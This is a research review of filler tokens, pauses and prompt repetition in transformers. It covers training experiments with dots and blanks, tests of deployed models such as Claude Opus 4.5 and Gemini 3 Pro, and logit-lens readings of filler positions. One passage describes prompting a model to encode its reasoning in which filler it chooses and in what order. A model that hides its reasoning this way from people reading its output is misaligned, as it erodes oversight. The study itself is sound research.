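Other researchers have placed pauses by a fixed rule or let the model decide when to pause. *Pause-Tuning for Long-Context Comprehension* (2025) puts one pause after each paragraph of a long text. In *Catch Your Breath* (2025), the model can output "don't know" to request another pause, and whether it does so depends on the particular word and its context. Such a model can use extra positions where they are most useful, but deciding only when to stop pausing adds almost no serial depth. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) trains special tokens to serve as a reasoning trace, so unlike pauses, those tokens carry content.

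### Dots in place of a worked solution

Language benchmarks mix many kinds of problem, and nobody knows which of them need extra width. Pfau and colleagues therefore built tasks that they knew how to solve in parallel. They trained a transformer with four layers and 34 million parameters from scratch on ten million examples of the three-number task described in the previous section. Half of the examples had a written solution between the question and the answer, and the other half had dots in its place. They also trained separate models to answer directly, with five times as many passes through the data.

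With lists of six numbers, each three digits long, models could learn the task with or without dots. As the lists grew, the accuracy gap between models with and without dots widened. At twelve numbers, the model with dots was right every time, while the model that answered directly reached 66% accuracy, which Pfau and colleagues describe as near random. Longer numbers had the same effect. With only eight numbers in the list, a gap appeared once each number had six digits.

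The direct-answer models solved the short lists, so they had no trouble with the format or the rules of the task. They also had far more training, so it is unlikely that they just needed more. However, the researchers made the task easier for all the models by supplying each number as a vector that marked its digits and its place in the list, so the models didn't have to assemble numbers from text.

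The other task, with the scrambled list, gave a less clear-cut result. The model has to count the pairs of numbers whose digits add up to a multiple of ten in every column. The best of five runs reached 93.6% with filler, 95.1% with a written solution and 78.7% with a direct answer, so filler provided about nine tenths of the benefit of written reasoning. Always giving the most common answer would score 63%. But the filler in this task repeated the input numbers, so only the three-number task shows what dots alone can do.

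To test whether the dots' positions held useful results, Pfau and colleagues took a model that had learned to solve lists of 14 numbers with 184 dots. They froze everything except the last attention layer and retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. This fits the method they had in mind, which uses one dot for each pair of numbers. A list of 14 numbers contains 91 pairs, so the method would need only about half of the dots.

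The retrained layer might have solved the problem itself, without using results stored at the dots. To check this, the researchers repeated the procedure with a task easy enough to learn without filler. On that task, the retrained layer reached 100% accuracy with only 2% of the dots. The steady rise in accuracy on the harder task therefore reflects work the frozen layers had done at the dots' positions.

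### Why step-by-step solutions did not teach it

The models did not learn to use dots unless their training data also contained a particular kind of written solution. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, accuracy on lists of 14 numbers stayed at about 71% in all three attempts, no better than direct answers. Adding solutions in a more natural step-by-step style did not help either.

For example, suppose the numbers are 15, 75, 22 and 13, labeled A, B, C and D. The style of solution that worked lists the sums of all six pairs in a fixed order, keeping only the last digit in each column. A and B give 80, A and C give 37, and A and D give 28. If adding a third number would make every digit of the sum 0, the entry is that number's letter instead, so the entry for B and C is "D". No entry depends on any other, so a model that has learned to work out the fourth entry from the question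 alone can still do so when the first three are dots.

In the step-by-step solution, the model first finds triples whose first digits add up to a multiple of ten, then checks only those triples' other digits. A, B and C pass the first test, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10, but fail the second, because 5 + 5 + 2 = 12. B, C and D pass both. Each entry depends on what came before, since the model writes about B, C and D only because they are the next triple in this list to pass the first test. If dots replace the earlier entries, the model no longer has the information it needs to write the later ones.

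Nine models were trained on a mixture of dots and step-by-step solutions. Eight of them did no better with dots than models that answered directly. The ninth did better, scoring above 95% on lists of ten numbers. It still reached 93% with a tenth of its dots, so it probably did not rely on them much.

Training on dots alone fails for a different reason. Pfau and colleagues point out that dense supervision is impossible when every intermediate token is a dot. The model gets feedback only on whether its final "true" or "false" was correct, which does not show which dot should have handled which pair. A written solution gives the model a target for every pair.

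Goyal and colleagues' models learned to benefit from pauses without being given parallel solutions. This is consistent with the results with dots because the two kinds of training provide different feedback. Pauses made up 20 billion of the 200 billion training tokens, and nearly all of them were followed by ordinary words that the model had to predict. A slightly better use of a pause makes those words slightly easier to predict, so the model can improve in small steps. The three-number task provides less of this gradual feedback.

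### Parity with pauses and hints

London and Kanade found the same learning problem with the parity task from the previous section. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of 20 to 300 bits. When the models received feedback only on the final answer, none did better than chance at any length, with or without pause tokens.

London and Kanade then added hints during training. A model with pauses received one pause per bit, and the target at the kth pause was whether the string contained at least k ones. The first layer of the two-layer circuit for parity computes these values, so the hints amount to a parallel solution. A causal model without pauses could not use these hints, because only its last position can read the whole string, so its hint at each position was the parity of the bits so far.

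The causal model without pauses fell to chance accuracy by the time strings reached about 100 bits. A model without the causal restriction, in which every position can read the whole string, stayed nearly perfect up to about 200 bits, and the model with pauses did even better. Much of the benefit of pauses in this experiment therefore seems to come from adding positions that can read the complete question. Padding plays the same role in Merrill and Sabharwal's proofs. The comparison between the two causal models is harder to interpret because they differed in their hints as well as their pauses. Keeping a running parity is a serial task, and a two-layer model is poorly suited to it.

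### Replacing written steps with blanks

Pfau and colleagues mixed written solutions and dots throughout training. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, instead began with complete solutions and gradually removed them. They used a harder version of parity, in which only some of the bits count and the model has to learn which ones.

In the experiment, each string had 30 bits, and the answer was the parity of 16 of them. Partial progress is no use on this task, because knowing the parity of 15 of the 16 bits does not help predict the parity of all 16. Earlier theoretical work had shown that standard training by small corrections needs an impractical number of examples if it gets feedback only on the answer. A written solution removes this obstacle by combining the bits in pairs, which gives eight parities of two bits, then four of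 four bits, two of eight bits, and finally the answer.

Huang and colleagues first trained a four-layer model on the complete solution. They then replaced results with blanks in stages, starting with the eight lowest-level results, then the next four, then the next two. The error jumped each time they added blanks and then quickly fell back. By the end, all 15 positions after the question were blank, and the model answered every validation problem correctly. Its attention patterns still followed the structure of the written solution. Each blank position attended to the two positions whose results it had to combine, and each layer handled one level of the calculation.

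They also proved that this schedule works in general for their model, with a number of examples that grows only polynomially with the length of the string. Each round of pairing needs one training stage and one layer, so 16 bits need four of each. But much of the solution was built into their simplified model. The researchers specified which layer would update which positions, allowed each position to read only from lower levels of the calculation, and rounded the attention weights to whole numbers after every update. Training only had to find the right pair of inputs for each position.

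In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) removed written steps without replacing them with filler tokens. Their tasks ask for the final state of a simple process, such as a running total that resets to zero when it reaches a fixed number. In many of the experiments, the process ran for 15 to 25 steps and the model had only four layers, so a model that learned to answer directly could not have used a separate layer for each step. Among models with the same number of parameters, those with longer vectors learned to answer without the written steps more reliably than those with more layers. This suggests that the models found parallel shortcuts rather than carrying out the steps one after another internally.

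As Tsilivis and colleagues removed more of the written steps, accuracy fell on inputs from a different distribution than the training data. A model that has learned to do without written steps may therefore match the written procedure on familiar problems but not on unfamiliar ones.

### What training shows about ordinary models

The experiments with dots and blanks show that extra positions can be enough to improve a model's answers, even when they contain no meaningful text. On the three-number task, a small transformer with dots solved problems that the same architecture could not learn to answer directly, though nothing in the text between question and answer could have helped it. These experiments don't show that models trained on ordinary text use filler in this way. The researchers chose tasks that split into parallel parts, and in most cases they also supplied the division into parts.

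Pfau and colleagues therefore expect large language models to use filler if such parallel problems are common in natural language and if ordinary text contains solutions that teach the parallel method. London and Kanade doubt that ordinary text contains such solutions, since most written reasoning goes step by step. A very large model might still learn to use extra positions in some other way, as the models of Goyal and colleagues did from pauses scattered through general text.

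### Training a large model to use filler

Baherwani and colleagues tried to train Qwen3-235B, a model thousands of times larger than the one Pfau and colleagues used, to make better use of filler. They chose it because it benefited from filler in only a narrow range of settings, which left room for improvement. They trained it with reinforcement learning on four-digit multiplication and multi-step arithmetic, letting it write its own filler before each answer and rewarding only correct answers. In the prompt, they listed the available types of filler and told the model that it could encode its reasoning in which types it chose and how it ordered them.

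The model soon began to use some kinds of filler far more than others. On multiplication, it settled on colours, fruits and the words of the NATO alphabet ("alpha", "bravo", "charlie") within about 30 training steps. On arithmetic, its choice of filler was still changing late in training. It also produced some filler of its own, such as lists of cities and shapes.

However, a model's preference for a filler is not evidence that the filler helps. The training did not directly correct the filler tokens, so the model's choice among them could drift as a side effect of changes that improved its answers. Baherwani and colleagues compared each filler's effect on accuracy before and after a 114-step training run on multiplication. NATO words raised accuracy by 2.9 points in the original model but lowered it by 1.7 points in the trained one. Counting became the most helpful filler, raising accuracy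 by 2.0 points.

Self-generated filler improved pass@8 (the share of problems a model solves at least once in eight attempts) more than pass@1 (its accuracy on a single attempt). Even on pass@8, filler added only about one point on multiplication. Baherwani and colleagues speculate that the model explores several candidate answers at once in the filler positions, but they have no direct evidence. They acknowledge that more varied answers across attempts would be enough to explain the pattern. If a model writes colours in one attempt and fruits in the next, it answers from a different context each time, which could make its answers more varied even if it doesn't explore several candidate answers within an attempt.

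The clearest test used 10,000 multiplication problems after training. The model scored 73.19% when it answered directly, 73.62% with random numbers placed in the prompt and 73.30% with random numbers that it wrote itself. Neither difference from the direct answer was statistically significant. Reinforcement learning had made the model much better at multiplication. In the 114-step run, its accuracy without examples in the prompt rose from 42.0% to 66.5%, but the improvement did not depend on filler. The 10,000-problem test covered only random numbers, so another type of filler, such as counting, might still help slightly.

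Baherwani and colleagues also tried imitation, finetuning Qwen3-235B on outputs in which Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that does benefit from filler, wrote a count or a row of dots before its answer. They varied the type of filler, trained on either the whole output or the answer alone, and used either all the problems or only those that Claude had solved. In every version Qwen3-235B became more accurate, but it was just as accurate without the filler. The examples contained Claude's filler and answers but not what Claude had computed in between. Unlike the parallel solutions of Pfau and colleagues, they gave the model nothing to imitate at the filler positions except the filler.

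## Prompting tests of filler tokens on deployed models

Claude Opus 4.5, whose outputs Baherwani and colleagues had Qwen3-235B imitate, uses filler without special training. Several other deployed models can do the same, although most of the models researchers tested in 2023 could not.

These tests need no access to a model's internal states. The experimenter asks the same questions with and without filler, tells the model to answer immediately, and compares the accuracy. Most tests put solved examples in the prompt to show the expected format. A ten-shot prompt contains ten examples, and a zero-shot prompt contains none.

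### The first tests, in 2023

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether written reasoning helps only because it gives a model more positions to compute in. On eight multiple-choice tasks, they replaced the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter assistant model with a row of "..." tokens. They tried many row lengths, up to that of the longest of the 100 chains of thought sampled for each question. Accuracy did not rise on any task, and on some it fell slightly.

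The dots had little room to improve accuracy on most of these tasks. Even written reasoning changed accuracy by less than five percentage points on seven of the eight, and the model already answered 96% of the easiest science questions correctly without it. AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, is the informative task because written reasoning raised accuracy there from 28% to 43%. The dots produced none of that gain.

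In Kshitij Sachan's experiments of the same year, the models wrote the filler themselves. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did not benefit, and they often made mistakes in the filler, such as skipping a number when counting to 20. GPT-4 gained about ten points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but showed no clear gain on three other mathematical tasks. The GSM8K gain appeared with two different prompts, so a quirk of wording probably doesn't explain it. But in a later test with other mathematics problems, GPT-4 gained nothing from filler.

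### Competition problems and generated arithmetic

That later test, Ryan Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), covered 17 models and found substantial gains in some of the newer ones. Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, used two sets of problems. One contains 907 mostly easy competition problems, many from MATHCOUNTS, an American contest for middle-school pupils. A typical problem asks how many ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs (the answer is 7 × 5 × 3 = 105). He avoided better-known competition sets because Opus 4.5 solved 80–90% of those problems without reasoning, however hard they were, which suggests that it had memorised answers. The other set contains generated arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99.

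Each prompt contained ten solved examples and a note that a count would follow the problem to give the model extra space. The prompt ended with "Answer:", and the instructions allowed only a number after that. With a count from 1 to 300, Opus 4.5's accuracy on the competition problems rose from 45.2% to 51.0%. With a count from 1 to 100, its accuracy on arithmetic rose from 46.8% to 58.7%. Both gains are far too large to be due to chance.

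The kind of filler made little difference to Opus 4.5. On the competition problems, 300 words of "lorem ipsum" placeholder text gave 51%, and a repeated ellipsis gave 50%.

Most of the gain came from the first few dozen numbers. On arithmetic, Opus 4.5 gained 9.7 points from a count to 30 and 11.9 from a count to 100. Accuracy fell at very long counts. At 1,000, Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were each about three points below their peaks. GPT-4.1, which never gained more than a fraction of a point on arithmetic, fell from 15.8% to 11.0%. Extra positions alone should not do harm, since a model could ignore them. Long filler must therefore do harm in some other way, perhaps by drawing attention away from the question or making the prompt unlike anything in training.

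### Which models gained

The table gives scores in percent for ten of the models. "Copies" means that the prompt stated the problem five or ten times instead of adding filler.

| Model | Competition: direct | Count to 300 | Five copies | Arithmetic: direct | Count to 100 | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0 | 44.0 | 42.3 | 44.0 | 52.2 | 54.7 |
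| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.1 | 38.0 | 39.4 | 36.8 | 42.5 | 42.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1 | 53.3 | 53.7 | 53.2 | 31.8 | 68.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 43.2 | 56.8 | 60.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 33.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.2 | 30.4 | 29.8 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.6 | 32.7 | 35.8 | 16.2 | 15.0 | 15.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.5 | 24.8 | 25.6 | 12.5 | 12.7 | 13.0 |
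| GPT-4 | 16.6 | 16.9 | 16.5 | 10.5 | 10.3 | 10.8 |

Eight of the 17 models gained significantly from filler on the competition problems, though GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3 only narrowly passed the 5% significance threshold. Five models gained on arithmetic. The models that gained most also solved the most problems directly.

Gemini 3 Pro lost more than 21 points on arithmetic with filler, although it gained from filler on the competition problems and from copies on both sets. The scoring may explain the drop. In a follow-up, *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), Greenblatt says that users cannot switch off this model's reasoning. He therefore counted an answer as wrong whenever the model returned any reasoning, and some amounts of filler made it return reasoning much more often. If he scored the arithmetic test the same way, the drop may be a poor measure of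 how well the model calculates.

Greenblatt also converted the gains into time. He had Opus 4.5 estimate how long each problem would take a strong secondary-school competitor, then calculated the solution time at which each model got about half the problems right. Repeating the problem increased that time by a factor of about 1.3 for every model he tested above a certain level of ability. The benefit of filler grew more gradually with ability and levelled off at about the same factor.

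Greenblatt first described the effect as very basic metacognition, because the model has to determine what to compute at each filler position without guidance from the tokens. Readers objected that a model can perform extra parallel operations without metacognition. He replied that he hadn't meant anything very precise by the term and should probably have chosen another word.

Both problem sets require a lot of arithmetic. Filler also helped on word problems that a person would find hard for other reasons, but arithmetic may still be the model's weak point on those. Greenblatt's results therefore don't show whether filler helps with any other part of mathematics.

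### Chains of facts

Greenblatt's follow-up used questions with almost no arithmetic. A two-hop question, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", requires a model to recall one fact and use it to recall another. A three-hop question adds one more step. The model had to give the final answer immediately. Greenblatt designed the questions so that always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

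| Model | Two hops: direct | Two hops: count to 300 | Three hops: direct | Three hops: count to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. As before, the Gemini scores may reflect hidden reasoning that went unreported. Greenblatt estimated a little under a 10% chance that this seriously inflated them. He had limited the replies to 20 tokens, which left little room for reasoning, and raising the limit barely changed the scores.

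These questions seem to test serial depth, because each look-up needs the result of the one before. Filler adds no layers, so the count must be helping the model use the layers it has, perhaps by letting it recall the first fact earlier or look up several candidates at once.

Another of his tests shows that a large model can do four look-ups in a row within its layers. He put tables of all the relevant facts into the prompt, so Opus 4.5 had to match entries but didn't have to recall anything. When he also repeated the problem and the tables, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. The number of look-ups alone therefore cannot explain the failures on recalled facts. Recalling a fact probably takes more layers than finding it in a table.

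Greenblatt also asked for sums of several recalled facts, which a model can look up in parallel. As expected, models were better at adding N facts than at following a chain of N facts, and filler helped substantially with the sums too. But the difference was smaller than he had predicted. If filler helped only on questions with independent parts, it should have helped much less with the chains.

One question came from a 2023 public bet about what future models would be unable to do without written reasoning. The task was to name the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 20% of the time without filler and 80% with it. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 never answered correctly in 128 attempts each.

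### Filler compared with written reasoning

Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems when Greenblatt gave it 12,000 tokens for reasoning. This was 45.4 points (about 412 problems) more than when it answered directly. Filler raised its accuracy by 5.8 points (about 53 problems), about 13% of the gain from written reasoning.

This comparison is only rough. Greenblatt ran the test with reasoning to check his answer key, not to compare reasoning with filler, and errors in the key probably keep any model below 98%. The model could also write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning, while a count to 300 takes about 600 tokens, given that a count to 100 takes about 200. Longer filler does not close the gap, since a count to 3,000 gave 50.2%. But the 13% figure depends on the mix of problems. Filler might recover most of the gain on problems just beyond what the model can answer directly, and almost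 none on hard ones.

The fact questions allow a similar estimate. Opus 4.5 answered 96.8% of them correctly with reasoning. If Gemini 3 Pro would do equally well with reasoning, filler gave it about 28% of the possible gain on two-hop questions and about 20% on three-hop questions. On the same assumption, filler gave Opus 4 about 18% of the possible gain on two-hop questions and about 2% on three-hop questions.

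These fractions are much smaller than the nine tenths that small transformers recovered on Pfau, Merrill and Bowman's scrambled-list task. Those models had trained on a task that splits into parallel parts, and their filler repeated the input, two advantages that competition problems don't offer.

### Sums, letters and chains of equations

Brauer and colleagues found that models with public weights also benefit, sometimes more than Claude does. They asked for the sum of two atomic numbers, a recalled fact plus a given number ("What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?"), and a letter in a name that the model must first recall, such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. A fourth task used equations with invented variable names and required no outside knowledge.

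| Task | Model | Direct (%) | With filler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 54 | 72 |
| Letter in a recalled name | DeepSeek V3 | 61 | 70 |
| Letter in a recalled name | Kimi K2 | 69 | 75 |
| Chain of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31 | 61 |
| Chain of equations (easier version) | Kimi K2 | 18 | 36 |
| Chain of equations | Kimi K2.5 | 31 | 46 |
| Sum of two atomic numbers | Kimi K2.5 | 39 | 48 |

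DeepSeek V3's 30-point gain on equations is the largest in any of these tests that controls for selection effects. In one problem, the model is given bec = 50 and cad = 2bec − 21, mixed with definitions of irrelevant variables, and must find 2cad − 29. Working step by step, it would get 100, 79, 158 and then 129. It could also merge the two formulas into 4bec − 71 before using the value of bec, a shortcut that makes a serial problem more parallel. We cannot tell from accuracy alone which method the model used, or whether filler mainly helped it find the relevant variables.

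On sums of two atomic numbers, adding counting filler turned 135 of DeepSeek V3's 1,500 answers (9%) from wrong to right. Its accuracy rose by only a few percentage points, so the filler must also have turned many right answers wrong.

The same model can benefit from filler on one task and not another. DeepSeek V3 gained 30 points on equations but showed no clear gain on Greenblatt's nested arithmetic. Qwen 3 480B, another large open-weight model that Brauer and colleagues tested, rose from 43% to 47% on letters and gained nothing on sums. This may be because filler helps only when a model can nearly solve a problem anyway, though a low starting score does not by itself prevent a gain, since Kimi K2 doubled its score on equations from 18%.

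### Filler that the model writes itself

Most of these tests used prefilled filler, but Brauer and colleagues also had Kimi K2.5 write its own filler before answering the equation problems. Its accuracy was 28.7% without filler, 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with a count to 25. The count takes more positions than the dots, which may be why it helped more.

These figures exclude the 29% of attempts in which the model did not follow the format, mostly because it skipped the dots. When the filler was prefilled, so that the model could not skip it, accuracy still rose from 31% to 46%, which suggests that excluding those attempts did not create the gain.

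Filler that Opus 4.5 generated itself also improved its scores. When Baherwani and colleagues had it write the word "pause" repeatedly, it scored 82.0% on four-digit multiplication, compared with 80.7% when they supplied the same words and 71.8% when it answered directly. On nested arithmetic, the three scores were 53.5%, 52.5% and 45.8%. The difference between writing and reading the words is about one point on each task and could be chance, and the architecture would lead us to expect little difference.

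### Thirteen models and 17 kinds of filler

Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models on four-digit multiplication and on nested arithmetic like Greenblatt's. They used ten-shot prompts, with a count to 100 as the filler. For ten of the models, the user can write the start of the reply, so the researchers began it with "Answer:" to leave no room for written reasoning. The table shows these ten models' scores, in percent, without and then with filler.

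| Model | Arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | 71.8 → 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 → 40.2 | 61.0 → 65.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | 70.6 → 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 → 14.1 | 77.0 → 82.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4 → 12.6 | 31.5 → 35.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 → 22.8 | 92.0 → 95.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 → 16.0 | 99.3 → 99.2 |
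| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7 | 69.6 → 69.2 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 → 13.4 | 42.2 → 39.2 |

Each score has a margin of error of a point or two, so the smallest changes may be noise. On arithmetic, the three closed models gained about nine to eleven points, while none of the seven open-weight models clearly gained. On multiplication, four of the open-weight models gained three to seven points. Opus 4.5's 11-point gain on arithmetic is close to the 12 points Greenblatt measured with his own problems and prompt.

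The other three models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, do not accept a prefilled reply, and their results need more caution. Opus 4.6's arithmetic score appeared to rise from 61.7% to 91.7% with filler. But about 90% of its outputs with filler contained written reasoning despite the instructions, and the researchers discarded them. If the model was more likely to reason on harder problems, the remaining outputs were mostly for easy ones.

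This selection effect added about ten points to Opus 4.5's measured accuracy on arithmetic, nearly as much as the real gain from filler. Without a prefilled reply, the model reasoned in about 60% of its outputs, and its accuracy on the outputs without reasoning was 67.4%. When the researchers supplied the start of the reply, almost all the reasoning disappeared and accuracy fell to between 57% and 58%.

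GPT-5.5 scored 99.8% on arithmetic and 98.5% on multiplication without filler. This left almost no room for a gain, so neither task can show much about the strongest models any more.

How a model is run also affects its score. On the same multiplication problems, Qwen3.5-397B scored 99.3% through a commercial service and 90.6% on the researchers' own machines. Baherwani and colleagues therefore use the comparison to judge the effect of filler within each model, not to rank the models.

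They also tried all 17 kinds of filler on three models. Only three kinds helped Qwen3.5-397B on multiplication, and only slightly. With some word lists, it stopped using its short answer format. Almost every kind helped Opus 4.5, none hurt it, and counting helped most. Random characters raised its accuracy on arithmetic but not on multiplication. Counting had no effect on Qwen3-235B's accuracy on ten-shot multiplication, though some other kinds helped. Every kind helped Qwen3-235B on a third task, which was to count the variables in a short piece of code. So a null result with one kind of filler on one task does not show that a model cannot use filler.

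### Repeating the question

In Greenblatt's tests, repeating the problem helped Opus 4.5 and Opus 4 about as much as filler did. For other models, repetition was more reliable than filler. On the competition problems, Qwen3-235B gained 4.2 points from five copies of the problem and an insignificant 1.1 points when the filler was a count to 300. On arithmetic, GPT-5.2 gained 8.3 points from ten copies and 1.2 points from a count. Large numbers of copies also did less harm than large amounts of filler. Opus 4.5 stayed at its best level on arithmetic even with 40 copies.

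Repeating the question in a prompt adds positions, as dots do, but it also lets the model process each word of the second copy with the whole question already in context. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tried to separate the two effects. They told seven models from early 2025 or earlier to answer without reasoning, and found that repeating the prompt significantly improved performance in 47 of 70 model-task combinations and worsened it in none. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops instead did not improve performance.

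Repeating the prompt produced the largest gains on tasks where the question comes after the material it refers to. In one task, the prompt lists 50 names and then asks for the 25th. Repeating the whole prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21% to 97%, because the second copy of the list came after the first copy of the question. Repetition also helped more on multiple-choice questions when the options came before the question than when they came after it.

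The failure of the full stops does not contradict Greenblatt's results. He also tested three of the seven models. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku gained nothing from filler, and DeepSeek V3 gained about two points on one of the two problem sets. Leviathan and colleagues also told the models to ignore the full stops. That alone may not matter, since Opus 4.5 gained just as much when Greenblatt called the filler a distraction, but nobody has tried the same wording on the older models.

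Copies help much less when a model can write out its reasoning. When models reasoned step by step, Leviathan and colleagues found five improvements, one loss and 22 results with no clear difference. In *Replay Before You Reply* (2026), copies raised the average score of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, by 3.09 points when the prompt demanded a direct answer and by 0.67 with ordinary prompts. Leviathan and colleagues point out that models often begin their reasoning by restating the question, so the models may already be making their own copy.

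Repeating the question can also partly replace examples. On sums of two recalled facts, Opus 4.5 scored 64.7% when the prompt stated the question once and gave no examples. Five copies of the question, still without examples, raised this to 84.7%, almost the 85.7% it reached with five copies and ten examples. Greenblatt says he does not know why. Examples mainly show a model what kind of answer to give, so copies may help partly because the model understands the task better.

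### Does filler only change how a model reads the prompt?

A reader of Greenblatt's post raised the same doubt about filler, suggesting that the prompt might signal that a correct answer is expected, and that the sentence about extra space to process the problem might cause the improvement, rather than the filler. Greenblatt tested this with Opus 4.5 on the competition problems.

| Prompt | Accuracy (%) |
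|---|---|
| No filler and no mention of it | 45.2 |
| Filler, described as extra space to process the problem | 51.1 |
| Filler without any explanation | 50.4 |
| Filler, described as a distraction | 51.1 |
| No filler, but a false statement that it would follow | 45.8 |

The gain appeared whenever the filler was present and almost disappeared when the prompt said there would be filler but included none. Baherwani and colleagues likewise found that removing the hint about filler barely changed Opus 4.5's accuracy on either of their tasks.

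These controls rule out the description of the filler as the cause, but the filler tokens themselves could still shift the model's general behaviour. When Baherwani and colleagues moved the repeated word "pause" from after the question to before it, the gain on multiplication shrank from 8.9 points to 1.6, and a gain of 6.7 points on arithmetic became a loss of 1.6. Brauer and colleagues found the same with their models. A shift in general behaviour should not depend so much on where the filler is placed.

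The order of the filler tokens also matters. On the task of adding a number to one recalled fact, DeepSeek V3 scored about ten points lower when Brauer and colleagues scrambled the counts and alphabets they used as filler, though it still scored higher than when it answered directly. Extra width alone does not explain the drop, since a scrambled count has as many positions as an ordered one. A scrambled count may be harder to ignore, because the model is always predicting the next token and an ordered count is easy to predict.

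The results for Qwen3-235B are the clearest sign that something other than extra computation is involved. On multiplication, the kinds of filler that hurt it most in zero-shot prompts, such as random numbers and the digits of pi, were among the most helpful in ten-shot prompts, while the kinds that helped most in zero-shot prompts hurt it in ten-shot prompts. Every kind added about the same number of positions, so that number cannot explain the reversal. The choice of filler also mattered much less when the prompt included examples. With 100 filler tokens, the average gain was close to one point in both settings, but the standard deviation across the 17 kinds fell from 5.2 points with no examples to 1.2 with ten. Some kinds of filler probably disrupt the answer format when the model has no examples to follow. With ten examples, the differences are so small that chance may explain part of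 the ranking.

A test with a hidden instruction supports the same conclusion for this model. Baherwani and colleagues told Qwen3-235B to multiply two numbers but to write "N/A" whenever the product was odd. Without filler, it never wrote "N/A". When it generated a count as filler, it wrote "N/A" for 98.8% of the odd products, while its accuracy on the other problems fell from 69.4% to 52.1%. A product is odd only if both numbers are odd, so the model could check this from the last digit of each number without multiplying. It probably had enough computation for this check without filler, so the filler seems to have made it act on an instruction that it otherwise did not follow.

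Opus 4.5 wrote "N/A" for 33.5% of the odd products without filler and 44.5% with it, and its accuracy on the other problems did not fall. On a harder version, which depended on the remainder after dividing the product by three, the rate rose only from 8.7% to 10.0%. Because Opus 4.5 already followed the instruction some of the time without filler, it may have improved on odd products either by checking them more reliably or by acting on the instruction more often.

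## Measurements of what models compute at filler positions

Researchers cannot tell from accuracy alone whether a model computes something at the filler positions or just behaves differently because filler is present. If the model's weights are public, they can check by reading the vectors at those positions, or by changing the vectors and seeing whether the answer changes. The weights of Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the models that gain most from filler, are not public, so the evidence comes mainly from DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B.

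### Where the answer position looks

Attention weights are the easiest thing to measure. They give the share of a position's attention that goes to each token. Brauer and colleagues recorded them in DeepSeek V3 while the model added a given number to one recalled fact, as in Mozart's age at death plus 93.

Without filler, the answer position (the last one before the answer) attended directly to the question, which received at most 15.8% of its attention, at layer 40. With filler, the question received only 3–4% at that layer, while the filler received 13% when there were ten symbols and 18% when there were a hundred. The filler positions gave 5–12% of their attention to the question in the middle layers, and at layer 40 the later ones gave about a fifth of theirs to earlier filler. With or without filler, 70–90% of the answer position's attention went to the instructions and solved examples.

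These weights suggest that information passes from the question to the filler to the answer. However, they show only how much attention a position gives each token, and trained models often give the most attention to tokens that carry no useful information, called attention sinks. Each layer has many attention heads, which work in parallel with separate weights. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in Llama and other widely used models, the first token often gets the most attention in 98% of heads. A common explanation is that a head's weights must add up to one, so its attention has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that sinks are also useful, because they slow the mixing of information between tokens and so make a model less sensitive to small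 changes in the prompt.

Punctuation can also act as an attention sink, so a row of dots might too. The answer position would then attend heavily to the dots without getting any information about the question from them. Attention weights would look the same if the dots did carry such information, so researchers also need to know what the vectors at the dots contain.

### Reading numbers at the dots

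To predict the next token, a model converts its top-layer vector at the last position into token probabilities. The logit lens applies the same conversion to a vector from an earlier layer or a different position, to see which tokens it makes likely. If the vector at a dot gives "74", tungsten's atomic number, a high probability when the question is about tungsten, the vector probably reflects work on the question, since the dot itself has nothing to do with that number.

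Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens to DeepSeek V3 on questions asking for the sum of two atomic numbers, with ten dots between question and answer. At each layer and position, they checked whether the highest-ranked number was the first atomic number, the second or the sum. The table shows where each value was easiest to read for the 244 of 1,000 questions the model answered correctly.

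| Value | Best position | Best layer | Questions where it ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic number | The label "Filler:" before the dots | 50 | 78.7% |
| Second atomic number | One of the dots | 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum | Answer position | 59 | 88.5% |

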